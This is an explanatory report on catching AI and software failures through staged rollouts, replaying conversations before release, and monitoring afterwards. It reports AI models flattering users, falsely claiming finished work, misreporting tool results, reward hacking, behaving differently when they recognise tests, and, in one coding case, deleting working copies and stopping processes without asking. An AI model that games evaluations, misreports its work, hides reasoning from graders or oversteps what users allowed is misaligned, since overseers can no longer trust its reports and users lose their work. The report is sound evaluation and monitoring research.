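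Authors can also change their wording once they know which words a chatbot overuses. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became less common in abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, kept becoming more common. That could be a more serious problem, because in research the word often means that a result has passed a statistical test. Readers may be misled about the strength of the evidence if a chatbot adds the word only for emphasis, but word counts do not show how often this happens.

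## Would a staged rollout have caught these failures?

Tests will always miss some faults, so developers also try to limit how many people a fault can reach. In a staged rollout, they release a change to a growing share of users and check the results before each increase. The method comes from ordinary software, where faults often cause crashes or error messages. Many AI failures cause neither, so it is harder for developers to know when to stop the rollout.

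### How a staged rollout works

Companies vary the details, but a full version has these steps:

1. Before the release, the team decides what to measure, which results will stop the rollout and how to restore the old version.
2. It gives the new version to a very small group, the canary, while everyone else keeps the old one.
3. It compares the two groups. If the canary group is doing clearly worse, the team carries out a rollback.
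4. Otherwise, it increases the share of users in steps, for example to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.
5. At some steps it waits for a soak period, even if nothing seems wrong.
6. It releases the change to everyone, sometimes except a small holdout group that keeps the old version for a month or more.

The comparison in step 3 needs separate figures for each version. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, describes a new version that receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The overall error rate is only 1%, which could pass for ordinary variation, but separate figures make the fault obvious. Google also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing the results before and after, because people may use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend. It recommends using no more than about a dozen measures, because staff may start to ignore a process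 that gives too many false alarms.

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) explains that each stage of a rollout at LinkedIn has its own purpose. The early stages limit damage. The 50% stage measures the effect of the change, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison, and it lasts at least a week to include people who visit rarely. Engineers sometimes add a stage at about 75% to check that the servers can handle the load.

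To decide when to expand a release, LinkedIn calculates a risk, |δ| × *r* × *q*, where δ is the relative change in a measure among users who encounter the new feature, *r* is the share of users who encounter it, and *q* is the share who would have the new version at the next stage. Suppose a feature that half of users encounter reduces their activity by 4%. The risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.5%, at the 25% stage and 1% at the 50% stage. If the company has set a limit of 0.5% beforehand, the release can go to 25% of users but no further. The formula also sets minimum values for *r* and *q*, so that a severe effect counts as risky even when it reaches few people.

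LinkedIn's settings favour speed. Its statistical test allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is safe. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the program recommends expanding. That rule makes sense for a new button on a site whose engineers can undo mistakes quickly, but it would be a poor one for a change that might harm people in a crisis, because evidence about rare harms is nearly always unclear after a week.

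When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through this procedure, 71% reached the 50% stage, in a median of 12 days. The procedure stopped the rest earlier, but those changes were not necessarily harmful. The formula treats rises and falls in a measure as equally risky, and engineers had probably intended some of those changes to have large effects.

### How large must a stage be?

Suppose a new version causes a serious failure for 1 in 100,000 users a day. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 user-days (one user-day is one person using the new version for one day) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the product has 100 million daily users, a canary group of 0.1% of them would reach this total in three days, and a group of 1% would reach it in about seven hours.

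On average, three people would experience the failure during those 300,000 user-days. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures a day, so even a short canary stage could prevent a lot of harm.

But the canary stage prevents harm only if someone is counting the failures. If the monitoring recognises only one failure in ten, the developer needs 3 million user-days for a 95% chance of noticing one, and about 30 people will experience the failure in that time. Extending the stage won't help if nobody has thought to look for this kind of failure.

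A single failure also doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version failed for 0.8 in every 100,000 users a day and the new one fails for 1. The developer would need about 35 million user-days in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, according to the formula used to size A/B tests. On the product with 100 million daily users, two groups of 10 million people would reach that total in three and a half days.

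A short rollout stage can miss a failure that takes time to develop, even if the stage includes many people. Testing with 300,000 people for one day and testing with 10,000 people for 30 days both provide 300,000 user-days, but only the longer test could reveal a problem that starts after two weeks. Some faults also appear only when a service is busy, so Microsoft runs each stage for a set number of high-load periods, such as workdays. Google says a canary stage should last at least as long as one complete piece of work. For a programming assistant, that could mean a session that someone leaves in the evening and resumes the next morning.

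### Crashes that a canary would have caught

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC.

The update required CrowdStrike's program to check 21 pieces of data about certain events in Windows, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody had noticed the mismatch since the feature's release in February because the tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. Four earlier updates also accepted any value there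 and worked normally on customers' computers, which gave the company confidence in the next update but was no evidence that it was safe.

CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the program itself, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, but it did not stage the frequent data updates that set what the program looked for. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first, and staff or an automatic rule had stopped the release there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes would have been hard to miss in a separate count of that first group. They might have been less clear in the overall count, since the number of connected computers normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

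Staging would have been especially valuable because the rollback did not fix computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% were back online.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar weakness. On 18 November 2025, its engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a program used this database to produce a bot-detection file, which Cloudflare sent to its entire network. The updated parts of the database returned duplicate entries, making the file so large that the software reading it crashed. Cloudflare restored most traffic about three hours later (Cloudflare, 2025).

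The engineers had staged the change to the database but not the release of the file it affected. This combination made the fault harder to diagnose, because a good file sometimes followed a bad one and the network briefly recovered. Staff first suspected an attack. An automated test detected trouble within minutes of the first customer errors, but finding the cause took far longer. If Cloudflare had sent each file to a few machines first, it could have seen that only those machines were failing.

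Cloudflare released its software in stages and could reverse a bad version automatically, but configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). In 2019, a security rule that skipped most of the usual stages had already caused one major outage, as Willison notes in *10 posts tagged “postmortem”*.

A staged rollout can also miss a fault if the early stages never run the faulty code. Willison quotes Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage. Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change. Two weeks after the release began, someone entered a policy with blank fields, the system copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. To catch the fault before it spread, Google would have had to stage the policy data as well as the code.

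Even for conventional software, canary releases prevent only some failures. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

### The AI cases

Crashes are easy to count, but the software that delivers a flattering answer or slightly worse code can record it as a success. A slower rollout would therefore have caught most of the AI failures only with a measure that the developer was not using.

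| Failure | Would a slower rollout have helped? | Signal it would have needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | It would have reduced exposure, but might not have stopped the launch | Sycophancy scores, and complaints sorted by model version |
| Claude routing fault, August 2025 | Not by itself | Answer quality on each type of server |
| Claude's other two server faults, August 2025 | Yes for stray foreign characters, doubtful for wrong word choices | A check for unexpected characters, and more sensitive quality tests |
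| Claude Code's lower reasoning default, March 2026 | Probably | Success on hard tasks under the old and new defaults |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Probably | Cache use and repeated steps in sessions resumed after an hour |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Only with a large comparison | Success on thousands of tasks with and without the limit |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Partly | A check of replies for hate speech, with an automatic stop |
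| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Partly, but blocking the requests beforehand would have been better | The share of edits that sexualised real people |

The GPT-4o update had already gone through one small stage, an A/B test in which users liked it. A longer test with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. But staff recognised the problem within days of the full release, and might also have done so in a release to 5% of users. That would still have been about 25 million people a week, enough to produce many complaints, though staff would have had to separate these from complaints by users on the old version.

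LinkedIn's way of calculating risk might also have helped. Xu and colleagues count a large rise in a measure as a risk because they have often seen apparent improvements turn out to be bad. Under that rule, more frequent return visits to ChatGPT would have been a reason to investigate before expanding the release.

The Claude routing fault was in effect an accidental slow rollout. It affected few requests for more than three weeks before the load-balancing change, and neither that time nor Anthropic's usual canary groups revealed it. More time would have helped little without a better way to detect it. Releasing the load-balancing change in stages could still have helped with diagnosis. If complaints had risen only among users whose traffic followed the new rules, staff would have known where to look.

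Stray Thai or Chinese characters are much easier to detect automatically, and Anthropic has since added a check for them to its release process. The bug in the code that chose words was harder to diagnose. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but restored the old code there anyway as a precaution. This was sensible because restoring the old code took little effort, while proving the new code harmless could have taken a long time.

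Of the Claude Code failures, a canary would probably have been most useful for catching the deleted reasoning, because software can count how often the cache fails without judging the quality of any answer. But the canary group would have needed enough resumed sessions, and staff would have had to examine those sessions separately from the rest.

The length limit was harder to assess because Anthropic introduced it with a new model. Users who noticed a difference could not tell which change had caused it. Anthropic could have given the new model to two random groups, one with the limit and one without, but a 3% drop would still have been hard to detect.

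Overlapping releases also made complaints harder to trace, because the lower reasoning default and the caching bug were both in place from 26 March to 7 April. Google advises running only one canary at a time for this reason. LinkedIn runs many experiments at once but assigns users to most of them independently at random, so the effects of one experiment are spread evenly across the groups in another. Slower rollouts overlap more, so a developer that adopts them without either precaution will find complaints harder to trace.

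Grok's antisemitic posts were obvious, but staged releases work less well for a chatbot that posts in public. If only 1% of Grok's replies had used the faulty instructions, there would have been far fewer hateful posts, but all X users could still have seen them. Responding quickly would have mattered as much as keeping the stage small. Staff noticed the bad replies only on the morning after the update, according to the company's statement, quoted by Engadget. An automatic check could have stopped the update overnight. xAI would also have had to stage changes to the surrounding code, where this change was made, just as Cloudflare had to extend its process to configuration.

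A short first stage for the image-editing feature might have looked reassuring if X had counted only pictures, because the surge that Conger and colleagues measured began about two days after the button appeared. Limiting the stage to a few users would also have reduced the copying that helped the trend spread, so X would have underestimated the demand. X would have learned more from looking at users' requests than from counting images.

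Even if X had given the button to only 1% of users, anyone who posted a photo could have become a target, including people without the button. This is a strong reason to block a known kind of abuse before any release. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports a deluge of complaints after the button appeared, but the pictures already existed by then.

X also stopped short of a full rollback. Conger and colleagues found that after X tightened its rules in January, Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website.

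### What a slow release costs

Staging delays good changes as well as bad ones. Before LinkedIn introduced its new procedure, a typical experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Xu and colleagues show that keeping a change at a small stage, which engineers often did out of caution, can increase the damage. Suppose a change reduces revenue by 1% among users who have it. Running it for two weeks at 10% of users loses as much revenue as 1.4 days of a full release, and the test may still be too small to detect the loss. Running it for two days at 50% loses as much as one day of a full release and gives a much clearer result.

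This argument works for small losses that a company can recover, but it does not justify exposing half of all users to a version that might encourage self-harm, however quickly the results arrive. When the potential harm is severe, a developer should start with a small group of users and look directly for cases of that harm.

Delay does more harm when the change is a security fix. Suppose attackers would break into 100 customers' systems a day if no customer had the fix. If the company spreads the fix evenly over four days, half of its customers are unprotected on average, so the delay leads to about 200 break-ins. An immediate release would prevent these break-ins, but a faulty fix would then affect every customer at once.

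Urgency was still a weak excuse for skipping a staged rollout in the best-known cases. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing the main change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When an internal testing tool could not handle the change, engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug and caused an outage of about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025). The urgent change had been staged, and turning off the testing tool could have waited. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to gather information about possible new methods of attack, so it was not an emergency fix either.

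A staged rollout also requires choosing who receives the new version first. Cloudflare starts with its employees, then moves to customers who use its free service. That order is defensible when the risk is a website outage, because paying customers have bought a more reliable service. It is harder to defend for a chatbot if the possible harm is psychological and the free users include vulnerable people. Volunteers agree to take part, but they are likely to be more enthusiastic and technically skilled than other users, so a trial with them may miss problems that affect people in distress.

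Some harms do not appear at any early stage. In December 2024, OpenAI's services were down for about four hours after the company installed new monitoring software. According to the company's postmortem, which Willison quotes, the software made every machine perform operations that took more computing resources as the group of machines grew, and this overwhelmed the systems that controlled the largest groups. A trial on a small group could have missed the problem. A brief check on a large group might have missed it too, because services kept working until their stored network addresses expired over the next 20 minutes.

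OpenAI could have found that fault by testing one large group of machines for an hour. Designing an early stage that would reveal how publishers, employers or competing firms react is much harder. A holdout group cannot fully solve this, since its members live in the same changed environment as everyone else. It is more useful for measuring slow effects on individual users. Xu and colleagues advise keeping a holdout only when the team has a clear question to answer, because most holdouts at LinkedIn ended without anyone learning anything from them.

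### What developers have changed

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that product teams whose systems handle customer traffic now release configuration changes in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback. The company says a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Its software now also falls back on the last working file when a new one is unreadable, so a fault that gets past the first stage should do less damage. CrowdStrike now releases its data updates to one group of computers at a time, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

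AI developers have adopted parts of the same approach, but their stopping rules are less precise. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour and to let volunteers try some models first. The first promise addresses what went wrong more directly, and it would be harder to abandon under pressure if OpenAI set a rule in advance, such as a mandatory pause when several expert testers object.

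Besides soak periods, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for changes to Claude Code that could make the model less intelligent. These measures would have applied to the lower reasoning default, which staff knew would reduce quality slightly. The caching change was meant to save time and tokens, so the new rule would have covered it only if someone had recognised beforehand that deleting old reasoning might also make Claude's work worse. Anthropic also told its engineers to limit model-specific changes to the intended model, because the length limit introduced for Opus 4.7 had affected two older models too.

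## Can harm be forecast before release by replaying real conversations?

A staged rollout reveals a fault only after the new version has reached some users. OpenAI has been trying to find faults earlier by giving an unreleased model real conversations that people had with an older one. This method, called deployment simulation, also produces a forecast that the company can check after release.

### How the replay works

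Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
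5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If 20 of 100,000 replayed answers contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Scores on difficult test prompts can't be read directly as forecasts.

The study covered the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate speech or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

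The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are better evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, which came from about 700,000 conversations in the model's second and third weeks of use. But after the release, the researchers had made the simulation more realistic and revised their first forecasts, so the study tests an improved version of the method rather than the forecasts OpenAI had at launch.

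### How good were the forecasts?

The most basic question in a launch decision is whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases across three launches, the actual rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts got it right in seven (54%).

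The difficult prompts led to six wrong predictions, three of them about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a change there, which is a real weakness. In the other ten cases the gap was narrower, with replay right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay correctly predicted 84% of the large changes.

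The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect), and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

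The researchers had committed in advance to testing replay against exactly that guess, that nothing would change. Replay did not beat it. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, on a score that penalised each forecast according to how improbable it had made the actual count. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
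| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have completed the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning called untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many rates barely changed between the two models. When a rate stays the same, guessing no change is nearly perfect, and a simulation that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 can only do worse. Replay was closer than that guess for three of the nine rates that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and for eight of the 11 that changed by more. The best example is the rate of misreporting what a tool did, which tripled, almost exactly as forecast.

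A few common kinds of misbehaviour also dominated the average score. Replay would have beaten the simple guess if the untrue-facts category alone had been left out. The researchers had also registered GPT-5.2's rate in that category as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting the mistake made the simple guess look better.

Replay was more accurate than estimates from difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content. But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmed.

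On this evidence, replay is useful for warning developers of large changes, which matter most to them, but it is not yet reliable enough for them to treat small differences in the forecast as real.

### Calculator hacking

The best and worst results both involve a habit that appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and counts it as a form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases.

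When the researchers later simulated the launch of GPT-5.1, their audit found the habit. It would therefore have been visible before release, even though the older model's conversations contained no examples to copy into a test. This is an advantage over a fixed set of prompts. But it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they ran the audit.

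The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. Replay predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it actually became about three times as common. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was solved.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Users' messages and the model now matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The researchers then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in users' messages mattered. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without simulation error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

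Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their software and the software ChatGPT used to produce its answers. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't stop users from changing their habits. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and the researchers warn that their results don't show how well replay would work for a model with entirely new abilities.

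OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to simulate the old model as well as the new one. Suppose a flawed simulation halves every rate. The old model's real rate is 20 per 100,000, its simulated rate is 10, and the new model's simulated rate is 15. Comparing the two simulated rates correctly shows a 50% increase, while comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate would wrongly suggest an improvement. The remedy works only if the flaw affects both models equally.

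Using this comparison, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that bad answers about mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged the forecast rate of forbidden sexual content low enough to release the model. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, though GPT-5.4 is a reason not to rely much on that result. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Forecasts are a weaker check on a developer if the method keeps changing before anyone can compare them with the outcomes.

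### Why realistic prompts matter

Replay also helps with models that recognise tests. If a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, its results are falsely reassuring. OpenAI has acknowledged that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but 99 to 100% of the records in each group of standard evaluations. It often identified tests from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

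A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of runs on tests for scheming and 76% of runs on tests for reward hacking. This is strong evidence that, at least for GPT-5.2, replay resembled ordinary use much more closely than those tests did.

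Newer models may be more likely to recognise replays as tests. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, it found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so Astra might voice such suspicions more often in real use too. Severe misbehaviour was rare in both replays, with 34 flagged cases for Astra and 73 for Sol among 54,218 tasks. Astra still had fewer flagged cases when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion. This is some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain the difference, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

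Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran its own artificial tests on Astra. In 41 to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model reasoned, Apollo found signs that Astra was aware of being tested. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about how well Astra was aligned.

### Simulating the tools

An ordinary chat is fairly easy to replay because the conversation contains all of the model's input. A programming assistant also reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, all of which may have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

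OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge, also a language model, the real and simulated versions of a session and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

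Part of this success came from repeatedly adjusting the simulator to do well on the test, although the researchers also strengthened the judge. In later replays with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, judges chose the simulated version about 42% of the time, so they could tell the difference slightly more often.

Unexpected tool responses can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one reply says that models start to reason about tests when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last read it. This happens in real use too, so a simulation in which everything works would also be unrealistic.

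Some evidence suggests that these coding forecasts are useful. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, replay suggested that when OpenAI's staff used it for programming, it would take actions that were seriously unwanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored actual staff use. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had allowed it to delete. Without asking, it stopped active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code on three others, which may have destroyed some unsaved work. OpenAI considered such behaviour rare enough to release the model but advised users to supervise long tasks. It also cautioned that staff use does not directly measure what will happen with customers.

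### Can outsiders do the same?

Only a developer has its users' private conversations. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for random guessing.

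In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but they can't show that a new model is slightly worse than the last. Replaying the old conversations did reveal GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one.

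Forecast errors were much larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to long tasks with tools. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, and hiding it from the grader made forecasts somewhat worse on average and much worse when a model concealed its uncertainty.

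Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings almost matched. This could mean that WildChat detects serious misalignment or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, that both methods measure general quality. Without the other companies' private data, they could not check whether WildChat predicted how often those companies' models misbehaved in real use. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models best, because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

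The original study has no known independent replication. The later results all come from OpenAI, so other developers would need to publish their own forecasts and outcomes to show whether the method works elsewhere.

### What replay leaves out

The simulation stops after one answer, so if the new model flatters someone who would then make a more reckless suggestion, the replay doesn't include that suggestion. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their early experiments. But they were estimating average rates, which a harm that builds up over weeks might barely affect.

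OpenAI tests longer exchanges separately, using a model that plays a difficult user, but these tests can miss problems too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on all of them, including the one for emotional reliance. But in real use, answers that encouraged emotional reliance were about two and a half times as common as with GPT-5.2, although replay had forecast a slight fall. Some of the rise may have come from changes in who used the model or what they discussed.

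Replaying old conversations can also miss harm from new kinds of use. Posts from before Grok had an image-editing button, for example, would have included few of the requests that the button encouraged. Replay can also miss faults outside the model. If OpenAI had a routing fault like Anthropic's, a replay on separate, correctly configured servers would not reveal it.

The researchers' sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations.

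Some failures are too rare to appear in the replayed conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers could replay more of the risky conversations and correct for the imbalance, or forecast rare failures from how likely each prompt is to produce them, but the study did neither.

The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so it can miss the same problems. If the graders overlook a subtle form of manipulation in both sets of answers, the forecast will still look accurate. Some graders also depend on reading the model's reasoning, which future models might express less clearly or learn to disguise.

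### Would it have caught the GPT-4o update?

Nobody has published a replay of the sycophantic update of April 2025, so we can only infer whether one would have caught the problem. The case is well suited to the method in one respect, because the flattery was common and much of it was visible in a single answer to an ordinary message. If, for example, the old version gave sycophantic answers 5% of the time and the new one 8%, the formula for sizing A/B tests shows that replaying about 1,100 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

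But someone would have had to count sycophancy, and even the 2026 study's list of 20 kinds of misbehaviour has no separate item for it. The nearest items are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, and replay underestimated both for GPT-5.4. The audit for new problems might have caught the flattery, since OpenAI's written rules already discouraged it. It might also have missed it, because a warm, encouraging answer can look like good service, much as it did to users in the A/B test.

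The simulation would also have needed users' stored memories, which OpenAI thought made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The old version was already too sycophantic, so comparing the new version with it would have shown only how much more sycophantic the new one was.

Replay would therefore probably have caught the change if OpenAI had asked a grader to look for sycophancy, but might well have missed it otherwise.

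## What can monitoring after release detect, and who sees the results?

Some failures will get past every test, rollout stage and replay, so developers also monitor the product after everyone has it. They use several methods, each of which misses things that another would catch. Most of the results stay inside the company, which largely decides what to look for and what to publish.

### What each method can see

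| Method | What it detects best | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints and ratings | Sudden faults that annoy people | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Continuous evaluations on live systems | Falling quality on known tasks | Anything the test prompts leave out |
| Automated classifiers | Known kinds of bad conversation | New kinds, and rare ones hidden among false alarms |
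| Privacy-preserving summaries of use | New patterns shared by many conversations | Rare cases, and effects outside the chat |
| Surveys and long-term studies | Changes in people's lives and opinions | Rare harms and short-lived faults |
| Public incident databases | Severe events that reach the news | Gradual or private harm |

User complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal problems that nobody expected. Users began complaining within hours of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the server faults of 2025. But people complain only about what they notice and dislike.

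In a continuous evaluation, a developer regularly sends test prompts through the same servers that customers use, but a fault that affects few requests may barely change the average result. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 test tasks a day, the model normally succeeds at 70% of them, and a misconfigured server lowers this to 50%. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, it receives eight of the tasks, and the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. If 16% of requests go there, the rate falls by 3.2 points, enough to stand out. Sorting the results by server would make the fault easier to find in the 0.8% case, but the developer would still need many more tests.

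Surveys and long-term studies are the best way to learn what happens to people after they close the chat, but they are slow and usually too small to detect rare harms. OpenAI's month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people, so a harm that occurs in 1 user in 1,000 would have affected about one participant.

### Why most alarms can be false

An automated classifier flags conversations that meet set criteria, such as showing signs of suicidal intent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

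OpenAI compares its search for conversations about mental health emergencies to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A developer can reduce these false alarms by making the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more real cases.

False alarms take time to check. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged conversation in the example, they would need about 840 hours to find the 90 harmful ones. They would also read 111 harmless conversations, many of them private, for every harmful one.

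False alarms can also hide a change. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, the classifier would flag 10,178 conversations instead of 10,089, a rise of less than 1%. A developer who watched only the number of flags would probably not notice.

In principle, the developer can correct for false alarms by subtracting the number expected, but this requires knowing the false alarm rate very precisely. If the developer believes the rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%, the corrected estimate will be about 12 harmful conversations in 10,000, although the true figure is 1.

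A second check helps much more. If another classifier with the same error rates examined only the flagged conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. But Kim and colleagues found that two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### How Clio groups conversations

Classifiers search for problems that somebody has already described. Anthropic built a program called Clio to find patterns that nobody has thought of, without staff reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

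1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model gives each remaining group a title and a description, again without private details.
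5. Another check by a language model removes any description that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups from general to specific, and staff explore them on a kind of map.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort because they often wander between topics. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to run Clio often.

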